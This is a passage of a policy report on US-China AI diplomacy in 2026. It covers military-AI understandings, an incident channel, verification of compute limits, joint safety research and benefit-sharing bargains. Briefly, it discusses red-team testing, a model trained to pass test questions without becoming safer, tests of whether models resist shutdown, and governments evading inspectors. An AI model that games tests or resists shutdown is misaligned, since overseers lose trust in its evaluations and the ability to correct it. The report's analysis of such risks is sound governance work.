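In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human judgement, according to The Straits Times. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel. He said that as AI advanced, the two countries would have to manage new kinds of risk and show that they could combine competition with "the responsibilities of leadership".

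His agenda overlaps with the one in the Chinese commentary on incident alerts, but on little else. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary mentioned neither tests before release nor human authority over decisions. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told the same outlet that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that. The "exchange" in Bessent's speech would require little, since the two governments could describe their testing methods to each other without either having to test anything.

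After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Bessent counted their understanding on military AI among the main achievements of the trip. According to AsiaOne, he described it both as an understanding that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and as one that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

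American and Chinese warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor choosing each target, because a human would often be too slow. A rule about "any" military decision would seem to forbid this automatic mode, while a rule about "major" operations would allow it and let each side decide what counts as major. Trump and Xi are much more likely to have discussed the second rule, if they discussed one at all.

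The word "involved" is also weak. An officer who approves 300 targets in an hour is involved in every strike but, with twelve seconds for each, controls few of them. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it used the stronger word "control".

Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control, but no military agreement. According to the same account, Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

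Xi may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported, since official accounts of summits are selective and Beijing may not have wanted to discuss its weapons in public. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a specific promise about war. Beijing did publish the commitment on nuclear weapons made in Lima in 2024, which favours the second explanation, or at least a weak agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

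In his speech to the APEC leaders, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). The September agreement is consistent with that promise because it involves two governments and regulates nobody. But the promise rules out much of what China has proposed since 2025, and probably anything that would require American companies to meet an international standard.

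Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents in Shenzhen the same day. Their joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and planned a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. AI does not appear in the declaration, though it would have been an obvious place to repeat the 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons and extend it to Russia.

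The meeting settled little, even on nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a new one that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits, since it has a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Trump also met Putin separately for the first time since their 2025 meeting in Alaska, which failed to end the war in Ukraine, and AP reported no breakthrough.

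### Did the November session take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI in or by November, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting they had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said in his speech that the leaders' meeting itself would advance the dialogue. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next session as due that month. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that officials had held one.

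Probably no separate session took place. China's commerce ministry had publicised the September talks within days, and Bessent would have had good reason to mention a second round when he listed the trip's achievements. Officials could still have met quietly. The two governments could also count the few minutes that Trump and Xi spent on AI in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. That would satisfy the wording of the September texts, but the two presidents were unlikely to settle thresholds and staffing in person.

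The next opportunity is the G20 summit in mid-December, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort near Miami. He has said that Xi will attend (RIA Novosti, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

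Trade will probably take up most of the two presidents' time. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of their trade truce, which they extended in September by only two months. Neither government has promised a result on AI. Given Trump's views, a G20 text with common rules for AI seems unlikely. But the two presidents could announce a date for the missed session, or name the offices that will answer the incident channel, without changing tariffs or agreeing on global regulation.

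### How the agreements do on the four tests

None of the agreements passes all four tests, though they fail in different ways:

| | Does it bind? | Can the other side check it? | What does it cost? | Who acts, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley declaration, 2023** | No | There is little to check | Almost nothing | Not specified |
| **Geneva talks, 2024** | No | Yes, officials met | Almost nothing | One meeting, no follow-up |
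| **UN resolutions, 2024** | No | Partly, through the help that poorer countries receive | Little | All member states, no deadlines |
| **Human control of nuclear use, 2024** | Politically | No | Little at present | No published procedure |
| **SI Dialogue, 2026** | Politically | Yes, it meets or it does not | Officials' time | A month, but no published date |
| **Incident channel, 2026** | Politically | Only in part | Possibly a lot | Not public |
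| **Human involvement in military decisions, 2026** | Unclear, as only Washington has described it | No | Depends on what "major" means | Not public |

The lack of legal force does not mean an agreement will fail. Informal arrangements can last when each side can see what the other does, and even binding treaties can be broken, as the Soviet Union did with one on biological weapons. But a promise that rests on one president's word is fragile, particularly in the United States. Trump's successor could drop the SI Dialogue as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order on AI safety.

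Verification is a more serious problem for the promises about weapons. An inspector could perhaps confirm that an officer has to authorise a nuclear launch. It would be much harder to find out whether that officer simply accepts whatever an AI system recommends, since this depends on software, training and habits that neither military would show the other. The nuclear promise is still useful, because officials in both countries can cite it against any general who proposes to automate the decision. But neither leader was likely to want a machine to make that decision, so they have given up almost nothing by keeping the promise. Their willingness to make it is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a promise that required them to give up something they wanted.

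The incident channel could be different, because using it honestly would require a government to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model, and perhaps to reveal what the model could do. The company might face lawsuits, and the rival government might learn about a new capability. Because of these risks, each side will be tempted to stay silent, and an honest report would be informative. If the United States told China about a failure that China had not discovered, it would be the first time either government had visibly accepted a disadvantage to keep an agreement on AI.

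Silence is difficult to interpret, however. Suppose Beijing thinks that a serious incident occurs at an American laboratory in one month out of five, and that Washington would report half of such incidents. After a month with no report, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an incident would fall from 20 percent to about 11 percent. If Beijing thinks Washington would report none, its estimate would stay at 20 percent. The governments could at least test the line by sending practice alerts at agreed times, to check that someone answers and can reach the right people.

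The two governments could easily improve the last column by naming an office on each side, setting a deadline measured in hours, and agreeing on a few examples that definitely count as incidents, even if they left the harder cases open. None of this would require them to share a model or slow its development. They may have decided some of this privately, and they have reasons to keep a telephone number secret. They have less reason to hide the threshold for an incident, because the companies that would have to report one need to know it too.

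### Dangers and benefits in the record

Four of the six measures in the table that both governments have publicly supported deal mainly with AI's dangers: the Bletchley declaration, the Geneva talks, the nuclear statement and the incident channel. The two UN resolutions, counted here as one measure, are mainly about spreading AI's benefits, and the SI Dialogue is meant to cover both dangers and benefits. If Beijing confirmed Bessent's account of Shenzhen, that would add a fifth measure on dangers.

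This fits the earlier argument that a shared danger gives rivals a stronger reason to deal with each other than a shared benefit does. But the count is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies and scientists exchange many of AI's benefits through trade and published research, without an agreement between governments. Governments can also state that AI is dangerous without committing the money, data and staff that a joint medical project would need.

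The UN resolutions are also mainly about how richer countries should help poorer ones benefit from AI. Washington and Beijing compete for influence in those poorer countries, and neither resolution calls for the two governments to build anything together. In September 2026 both governments put "benefits" on the agenda of their new dialogue, but ten weeks later neither had publicly proposed a project under that heading.

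## What joint work on AI safety would not strengthen the rival?

If American and Chinese engineers started a joint project on AI, each government would worry about what the other side's engineers learned from it. Bucknall and colleagues examined that worry for technical safety research and concluded that some of this research is much less risky to share than the rest.

### What rivals have shared before

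Rivals have cooperated on sensitive technology for several reasons. Some dangers cross borders, so the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Some projects are too expensive for one country, such as the fusion reactor ITER, which the United States, Russia and China are building with other partners.

The United States gave the Soviet Union its designs for nuclear locks. Bucknall and colleagues note that the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The Open Skies Treaty set in advance what a visiting country could learn from a surveillance flight. Aircraft could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

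In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the American test site in Nevada, and within a month American scientists measured one at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Americans put a cable in the ground near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, after agreeing on new inspection rules.

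In each case the two sides could say exactly what they were sharing, whether it was a lock, a photograph of known sharpness or the size of an explosion. AI safety research is harder to separate from work that makes models more useful. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the models less likely to give harmful answers but also more useful, so a country that shared the technique to improve safety would also help its rival build a better product.

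### Four risks and four kinds of work

That example illustrates one of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, which is that joint safety work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. Another risk, and the one that worries the leading country most, is that it could help the rival in particular. These two risks can be hard to separate. For example, Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 researchers there published a design for very deep neural networks that greatly advanced the whole field. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a Chinese AI company.

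Joint work could also expose secrets. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks might need to know where those networks are weak. Finally, a partner could use its access for sabotage, perhaps by hiding a flaw in software that both sides would rely on.

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of work against these risks. Verification here means research into ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power was used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures, including common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. Evaluations are tests of what models can do.

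| | Advances dangerous capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

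Joint work on protocols is the least likely to strengthen the rival, because protocols mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

Verification research is nearly as safe because verification confirms a claim that someone has already made, and the two sides can choose claims that reveal little. But an inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees its security systems, and a partner who helps design the checking equipment could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

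Evaluations are more sensitive because testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A rival who learned a similar technique from a joint test could use it immediately. Shared infrastructure is risky because computers bought for safety research can also train other models.

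How governments work together seems to matter at least as much as the area they work on. Two governments that use the same published testing software reveal very little to each other, even though they are sharing infrastructure. Verification can be riskier if it requires them to exchange chip designs.

These ratings are judgements that Bucknall and colleagues based on published work and their own dealings with experts. They call their list of areas incomplete, and they left the benefits of each area for later research, so the table cannot show which project is most worth doing.

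Grieco's formula offers one way to weigh a country's own gain against its rival's larger gain. Suppose an AI accident in China would do 30 units of damage to each country, and shared testing methods would cut its probability from 10 to 8 percent. Each country then gains an expected 0.6 units. If China also gets a private advantage of g, the exchange is worth 0.6 − kg to the United States, where k is the weight Washington gives to relative gains. At k = 1, Washington should accept unless g is more than 0.6, and at k = 3 unless g is more than 0.2. In 2024, a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University produced a joint glossary of AI terms. The glossary gives China almost no private advantage, but by itself it probably prevents few accidents.

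### Fewer joint papers

Scientists have continued to cooperate, though less than before. Bucknall and colleagues' co-authorship figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory showing more than 46,000 joint US-Chinese papers on AI over a decade, but a ten-year total can hide a recent decline.

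*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that joint publications between the two countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. It also links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to reduced collaboration between the two countries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and found that collaboration peaked in 2017–2021. They call the years since a "strategic bifurcation".

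The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) cites a count by the magazine WIRED of papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. About 3 percent of more than 5,000 papers, or roughly 150, involved both American and Chinese institutions. But more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions relied on Meta's Llama models, and more than 60 by American authors used Alibaba's Qwen. When companies publish their models, researchers can build on each other's work without ever meeting.

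Politics could reduce the number of joint papers further. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) reported that by May members of Congress were discussing a ban on using federal research money for work with certain Chinese institutions. China's scientific collaboration with the United States across all fields has declined since 2019, while its links with the European Union have grown stronger, according to Research Information's *China “reshaping global research networks”*.

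China has been doing more safety research. ETO's *AI safety* statistics for 2019–2024 list 11,829 papers with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors, but the Chinese number grew by 365 percent over the period, compared with 66 percent for the American number. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that such counts are estimates that use a very broad definition of safety and exclude papers published only in Chinese. Even so, an exchange of safety research would no longer consist mainly of the United States sharing its work with China.

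### Exchanging ways to test a model

Bucknall and colleagues rated broad areas, not particular projects. The ratings below are this report's own, based on their four risks, and cover two projects, each in a cautious and a more ambitious version.

| | Advances dangerous capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
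| **Testing: how to organise the tests** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Testing: the prompts and dangerous questions** | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal |
| **Disease: trial results and candidate drugs** | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Disease: a jointly trained model** | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Both governments have shown some interest in the first project, at least in general terms. Singer (2026), who also worked on Bucknall and colleagues' paper, makes much the same distinction as the table in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He would have the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not have them share the prompts these teams use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields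 such as biology.

Suppose an American laboratory has found that a two-week red-team exercise catches failures that a two-day one misses. A Chinese laboratory that learned this could test for longer without learning any more about how to build a powerful model, though it might gain a little by releasing its models with more confidence. If it also received the test questions, it could train a model to pass them without making the model any safer, which is a reason to keep even harmless test questions private.

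China has its own methods to offer. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his own company's. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

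Hacking worries both governments now, but a good test of a model's hacking ability is close to a guide to hacking. Tests of whether a model resists being switched off would give away less, though Chinese officials may be less interested in them. At a first meeting, the two governments could avoid this problem by discussing how to run tests without discussing the content of any of them.

Analysts in both countries think this much is possible without better relations. Daniel Castro of the American think tank ITIF argues in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) that the two countries do not need common laws to carry out joint research or red-team tests. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, makes a similar case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Singer is stricter about the terms and would reject any deal that relaxed chip controls in return for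 Chinese safety commitments.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* is less encouraging about the institutions that would do this work. It notes that governments have been replacing "safety" with "security" in the names of their AI institutes, and interprets this as a shift in focus from a shared danger to competitive advantage. A new name is weak evidence of what an institute's staff will do, but an official whose job is to preserve an American lead may be slow to respond to a Chinese tester.

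### Working on one disease

The danger of a medical project depends heavily on the disease chosen. A model that helps design influenza vaccines may have to predict which mutations let the virus escape immunity, and someone could use those predictions to make a worse virus. Alzheimer's disease would be a safer place to start because it involves no such pathogen, and it affects millions of people in both countries.

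A jointly trained drug-design model would carry some danger, because a model that designs drugs can also design poisons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had set their software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. This is the main reason a jointly trained model has a much worse rating in the table than an exchange of results.

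In the cautious version, each country would run its own models on its own computers. Laboratories would exchange the most promising molecules and their test results, and hospitals in both countries would run trials under the same plan. Patient records could stay at each hospital, which would run an agreed program on them and send out only the totals. Totals can still identify people when very few patients share a rare gene.

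The project would probably benefit both China's and America's drug industries. The most likely form of sabotage is false data, which could waste years of work. Each side could protect itself by repeating the most important experiments, much as laboratories checked batches of Soviet smallpox vaccine.

The cautious version looks technically manageable but would be hard to fund. The science agreement between the two governments excludes AI, and the ban that Peng describes could stop American universities from taking part. An exchange on how to organise tests needs little more than a few officials and engineers. It is also directly relevant to the danger from AI, while an Alzheimer's project would mainly help patients and give the two sides practice in working together.

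### What can inspectors check today?

Joint research on verification would be useful partly because existing methods have large gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into checking that known data centres are being used as their owners declare and checking that nobody is running an undeclared one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection of known sites as "currently deployable". Inspectors could count chips and see whether a data centre is switched off, but visits take a lot of labour and do not show what happens between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that greater physical access can often make up for this.

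It is much harder to tell what a running data centre is computing. Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to find out or to catch a lie: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors for things like power use, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments will probably be able to evade the first three, which rely on equipment, until researchers make substantial progress. The last three rely on people and need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

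Part of the difficulty is that American and Chinese inspectors would not trust each other's chips to report accurately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the connection between a whole cluster of computers and the outside world. It leaves open how to decide whether the work inside the cluster is allowed.

If companies had to test models before release, inspectors would also need to confirm that the model a company released was the one it tested. They could take a digital fingerprint of the model's file after the test and compare it with that of the file in use, but this would require access to the company's servers, and every update would change the fingerprint. A complete shutdown of a data centre is therefore easier to check than a testing rule, although governments are much less likely to agree to a shutdown.

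*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, as long as the owner is not hiding them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

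Sales records help, but they are more useful for finding out who owns chips than where the chips are. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They could not rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a government were actively hiding it. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

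Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 hidden chips would exceed the lowest limit in about three days but would take almost eight years to exceed the highest. With 100,000 chips, exceeding the highest limit would take less than ten months. Stricter limits are therefore harder to enforce, and better algorithms will push governments towards them by reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model.

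The two governments could test their inspectors by repeating the 1988 experiment, this time with computers. Each would set aside a small cluster of old chips and run ten jobs on it, deciding by coin toss whether each job kept or broke an agreed rule. The other side's inspectors would then try to identify which jobs had broken the rule. Inspectors who guessed would have about a 1 percent chance of getting nine or more right, so a good score would be hard to dismiss. If both sides used published models, neither would have to reveal anything about its best ones.

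## Could a share of AI's benefits buy restraint?

Inspectors can check a limit on AI only if both governments have a reason to accept one. Fear of a disaster is one possible reason, and a share of AI's benefits is another. The leading country could promise its rival a secure part of the gains from advanced AI if the rival agreed to stop racing. This is one use of benefit sharing, which means giving other states part of the wealth, knowledge or access that advanced AI produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) finds that many supporters of benefit sharing mainly want to help poorer countries grow or depend less on foreign technology. Others want something in return, such as support for safety rules.

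### What restraint would cost

Suppose a race between two countries offers a prize of 120. The leader wins with probability 0.7, each side pays 10 to take part, and there is a 0.2 chance of a disaster in which all is lost. Racing is then worth

0.8 × 0.7 × 120 − 10 = 57.2

to the leader and

0.8 × 0.3 × 120 − 10 = 18.8

to the rival. Now suppose that a slower but safe joint path would yield 100. The leader needs at least 57.2 of this, so it can offer the rival up to 42.8. Any rival share between 18.8 and 42.8 makes both sides better off than racing.

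In this example, both sides can gain from a deal only because racing risks a disaster. Without that risk, racing would be worth 74 to the leader and 26 to the rival, which add up to 100 and leave nothing to bargain over. A leader that saw no danger would therefore insist on 74. A rival that did fear a disaster might still accept the remaining 26, since it expects only 18.8 from racing. So a government has a reason to hide its fear when bargaining over shares, even though it has a reason to exaggerate the danger when it wants its rival to slow down.

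What the leader shares also matters. Medicines would hardly change the rival's chance of winning, but technology that raised it from 0.3 to 0.4 would make racing worth 28.4 to the rival, which could then demand 9.6 more to stay out. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology leads a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way and argues that greater danger does not slow it, but guaranteeing the loser a large enough share of AI's benefits does. As in the earlier table of common harm, a government that is sure its rival will race does better to race too, because the harm falls on both sides either way. The guaranteed share slows the race because coming second no longer means losing everything.

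However, sharing the prize would not remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how much a delay must improve safety before competing laboratories will accept it. With two laboratories, each requires at least twice as much added safety as a single owner of both would, even if speed no longer affects who gets the prize, because each gets the full benefit of finishing early but bears only half of the added danger.

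### Who would enforce the division?

The commitment problem arises again here, because the rival would have to stop racing now and the leader would pay later, when it might be too strong for anyone to make it pay. If the leader promises 30 and the rival would get nothing from a broken promise, the rival needs to be at least 63 percent confident of payment for the deal to be better than racing. Even if the leader promises 42.8, the largest share it would offer, the rival needs to be at least 44 percent confident.

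The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its most advanced work without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This would help only while the halted programme stayed competitive. If a pause cut China's chance of winning a resumed race from 0.3 to 0.2, racing would be worth only 9.2 to China, and the United States could push China's share down towards that figure. China would be safer if the American programme paused too.

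In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They find that most of the usual ways to make a promise believable are too weak. A sacrifice made today to show good intentions proves little, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice to avoid being attacked while it grew stronger. A state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation has less reason to protect its reputation. Even sincere leaders might change their minds or lose office before the time came to keep the promise.

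They see more promise in escrow, where a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

Suppose the United States has deposited chips worth 50 as a guarantee that it will give its rival a share worth 30. If it withheld the share, it would forfeit the chips and lose more than it saved. But if AI made the share worth 300 while the chips were still worth 50, the United States would gain by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest also consider depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful. They point out that a state with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force, though the host might manage to destroy it first.

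A partial guarantee could still help. Other governments may doubt that AI can give anyone lasting dominance, or expect to catch up within a few years. Patell and Guest argue that these governments need only enough reassurance to make an attack or a reckless race look like the worse choice.

### What nuclear assistance bought

The nearest precedent is the sharing of civilian nuclear technology. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and generating electricity. The superpowers never pooled much material, but the agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under its Atoms for Peace programme, the United States also gave dozens of countries reactors, fuel or training in return for promises to use them peacefully.

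The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this exchange into a general rule. Its members, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

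Such help went wrong in India. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it called the test a peaceful explosion, which the older agreements had not clearly ruled out. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules.

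Scholars disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance generally spread nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received it were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire the bomb, particularly if they faced military threats. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig attributed the spread to a narrower class of sensitive help, such as weapon designs and plants for making bomb material.

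Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the danger of civilian nuclear programmes leading to weapons was overstated. A civilian programme gives a country useful skills, but it also attracts outside attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. In the 1970s, for example, the United States threatened South Korea's reactor financing and security ties, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium.

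Withdrawing help does not always produce restraint. The Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb in 1957, broke the promise two years later and withdrew its experts in 1960, but China still tested its own bomb in 1964. South Korea relied on the United States for its defence, while China was large enough to continue alone and was already falling out with the Soviet Union. An American threat to cut off AI benefits would probably work better on a dependent ally than on Beijing.

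The superpowers had earlier failed to reach a nuclear bargain with each other. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from the mines onwards. The authority would share the benefits of nuclear energy and punish violators, and no country could veto a punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

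The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls to follow. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have disarmed before it could check what the Soviets were doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

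Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin was already determined to have a bomb. But a deal between Washington and Beijing would resemble the plan more than the later treaty, because most countries that accepted civilian nuclear help were not giving up a serious chance of becoming the leading nuclear power.

### Offers to countries that could not win

Countries without leading AI companies would probably accept restraint in return for a smaller share of the benefits. If a country had only a 2 percent chance of winning the race in the first example, taking part would have a net value of −8.1 to it, so it would do better to stay out. Any benefit it received for staying out would then be a gain, because it would not be giving up a real chance of winning. It might still refuse terms that left it dependent.

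In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure an advantage in powerful AI and deny chips to its adversaries. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy, an offer he compared to Atoms for Peace. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and take the same bargain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he added that members should share chips, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Countries less like the first members could join later if they met the coalition's standards.

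The coalition has something to gain from this. According to Carnegie Endowment research (2026), even the United States would need other democracies' help to supply all the data centres and power that AI will require. Partners can supply land, electricity and money, and their help makes export controls more effective. An American coalition, Pax Silica, already exists to secure AI supply chains. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* reports that Israel and Qatar joined it within 48 hours of each other in January. Qatar is a monarchy, so Washington seems to care more about what members can supply than whether they are democracies.

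Other proposals use chips as both the reward and the penalty. *Chips for Peace*, by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a coalition whose members would regulate AI at home, prevent the spread of dangerous systems and share benefits to compensate members for the burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict outsiders' access to the best chips. Countries would have good reason to accept such an offer only if they could rely on the supplier.

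Recent American policy makes a promise of access less credible. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that, a day after Amodei published his June essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its newest models. At the beginning of July, the European Commission was still hoping for access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). If American allies can lose access suddenly, a rival has even less reason to give up its AI programme in exchange for such a promise.

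China, too, offers poorer countries training, infrastructure and a seat in the world AI organisation it has proposed, and "shared benefits" is one of the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through its own partnership for AI in developing countries. When both powers make offers, a poorer country can bargain for better terms, but neither power can then insist on strict safety conditions without risking that the country accepts the other's offer.

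Open-weight models are probably the most useful thing China shares. A hospital in Kenya can run Kimi or Qwen on its own or rented computers without asking Beijing, and nobody can withdraw the copy it already has. The hospital therefore doesn't have to trust China to keep a promise of access, but China can't demand anything in return, since the model is available to everyone, including criminals.

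Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if a follower released open models four months behind the leaders, American defenders would have only that long to prepare before every terrorist had the same abilities. The free models would also undercut American companies that sell exclusive access. An agreement to limit dangerous models would therefore have to limit open release too, and China would lose one of its main ways of winning over other countries.

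The possible forms of payment differ in whether the leader can take them back and whether they help the recipient race:

| What the leader shares | Can it take this back? | Does it help the recipient build advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Not after payment | Yes, if spent on chips or engineers |
| **Use of a model over the internet** | At any time | Somewhat, through distillation |
| **Rented computing power** | At any time | Yes, unless the owner limits its use |
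| **Open-weight models** | No | Yes, and everyone else too |
| **Knowledge of how to make a medicine** | No | Hardly |
| **A place in a joint laboratory** | Only by shutting the partner out | Yes, a great deal |

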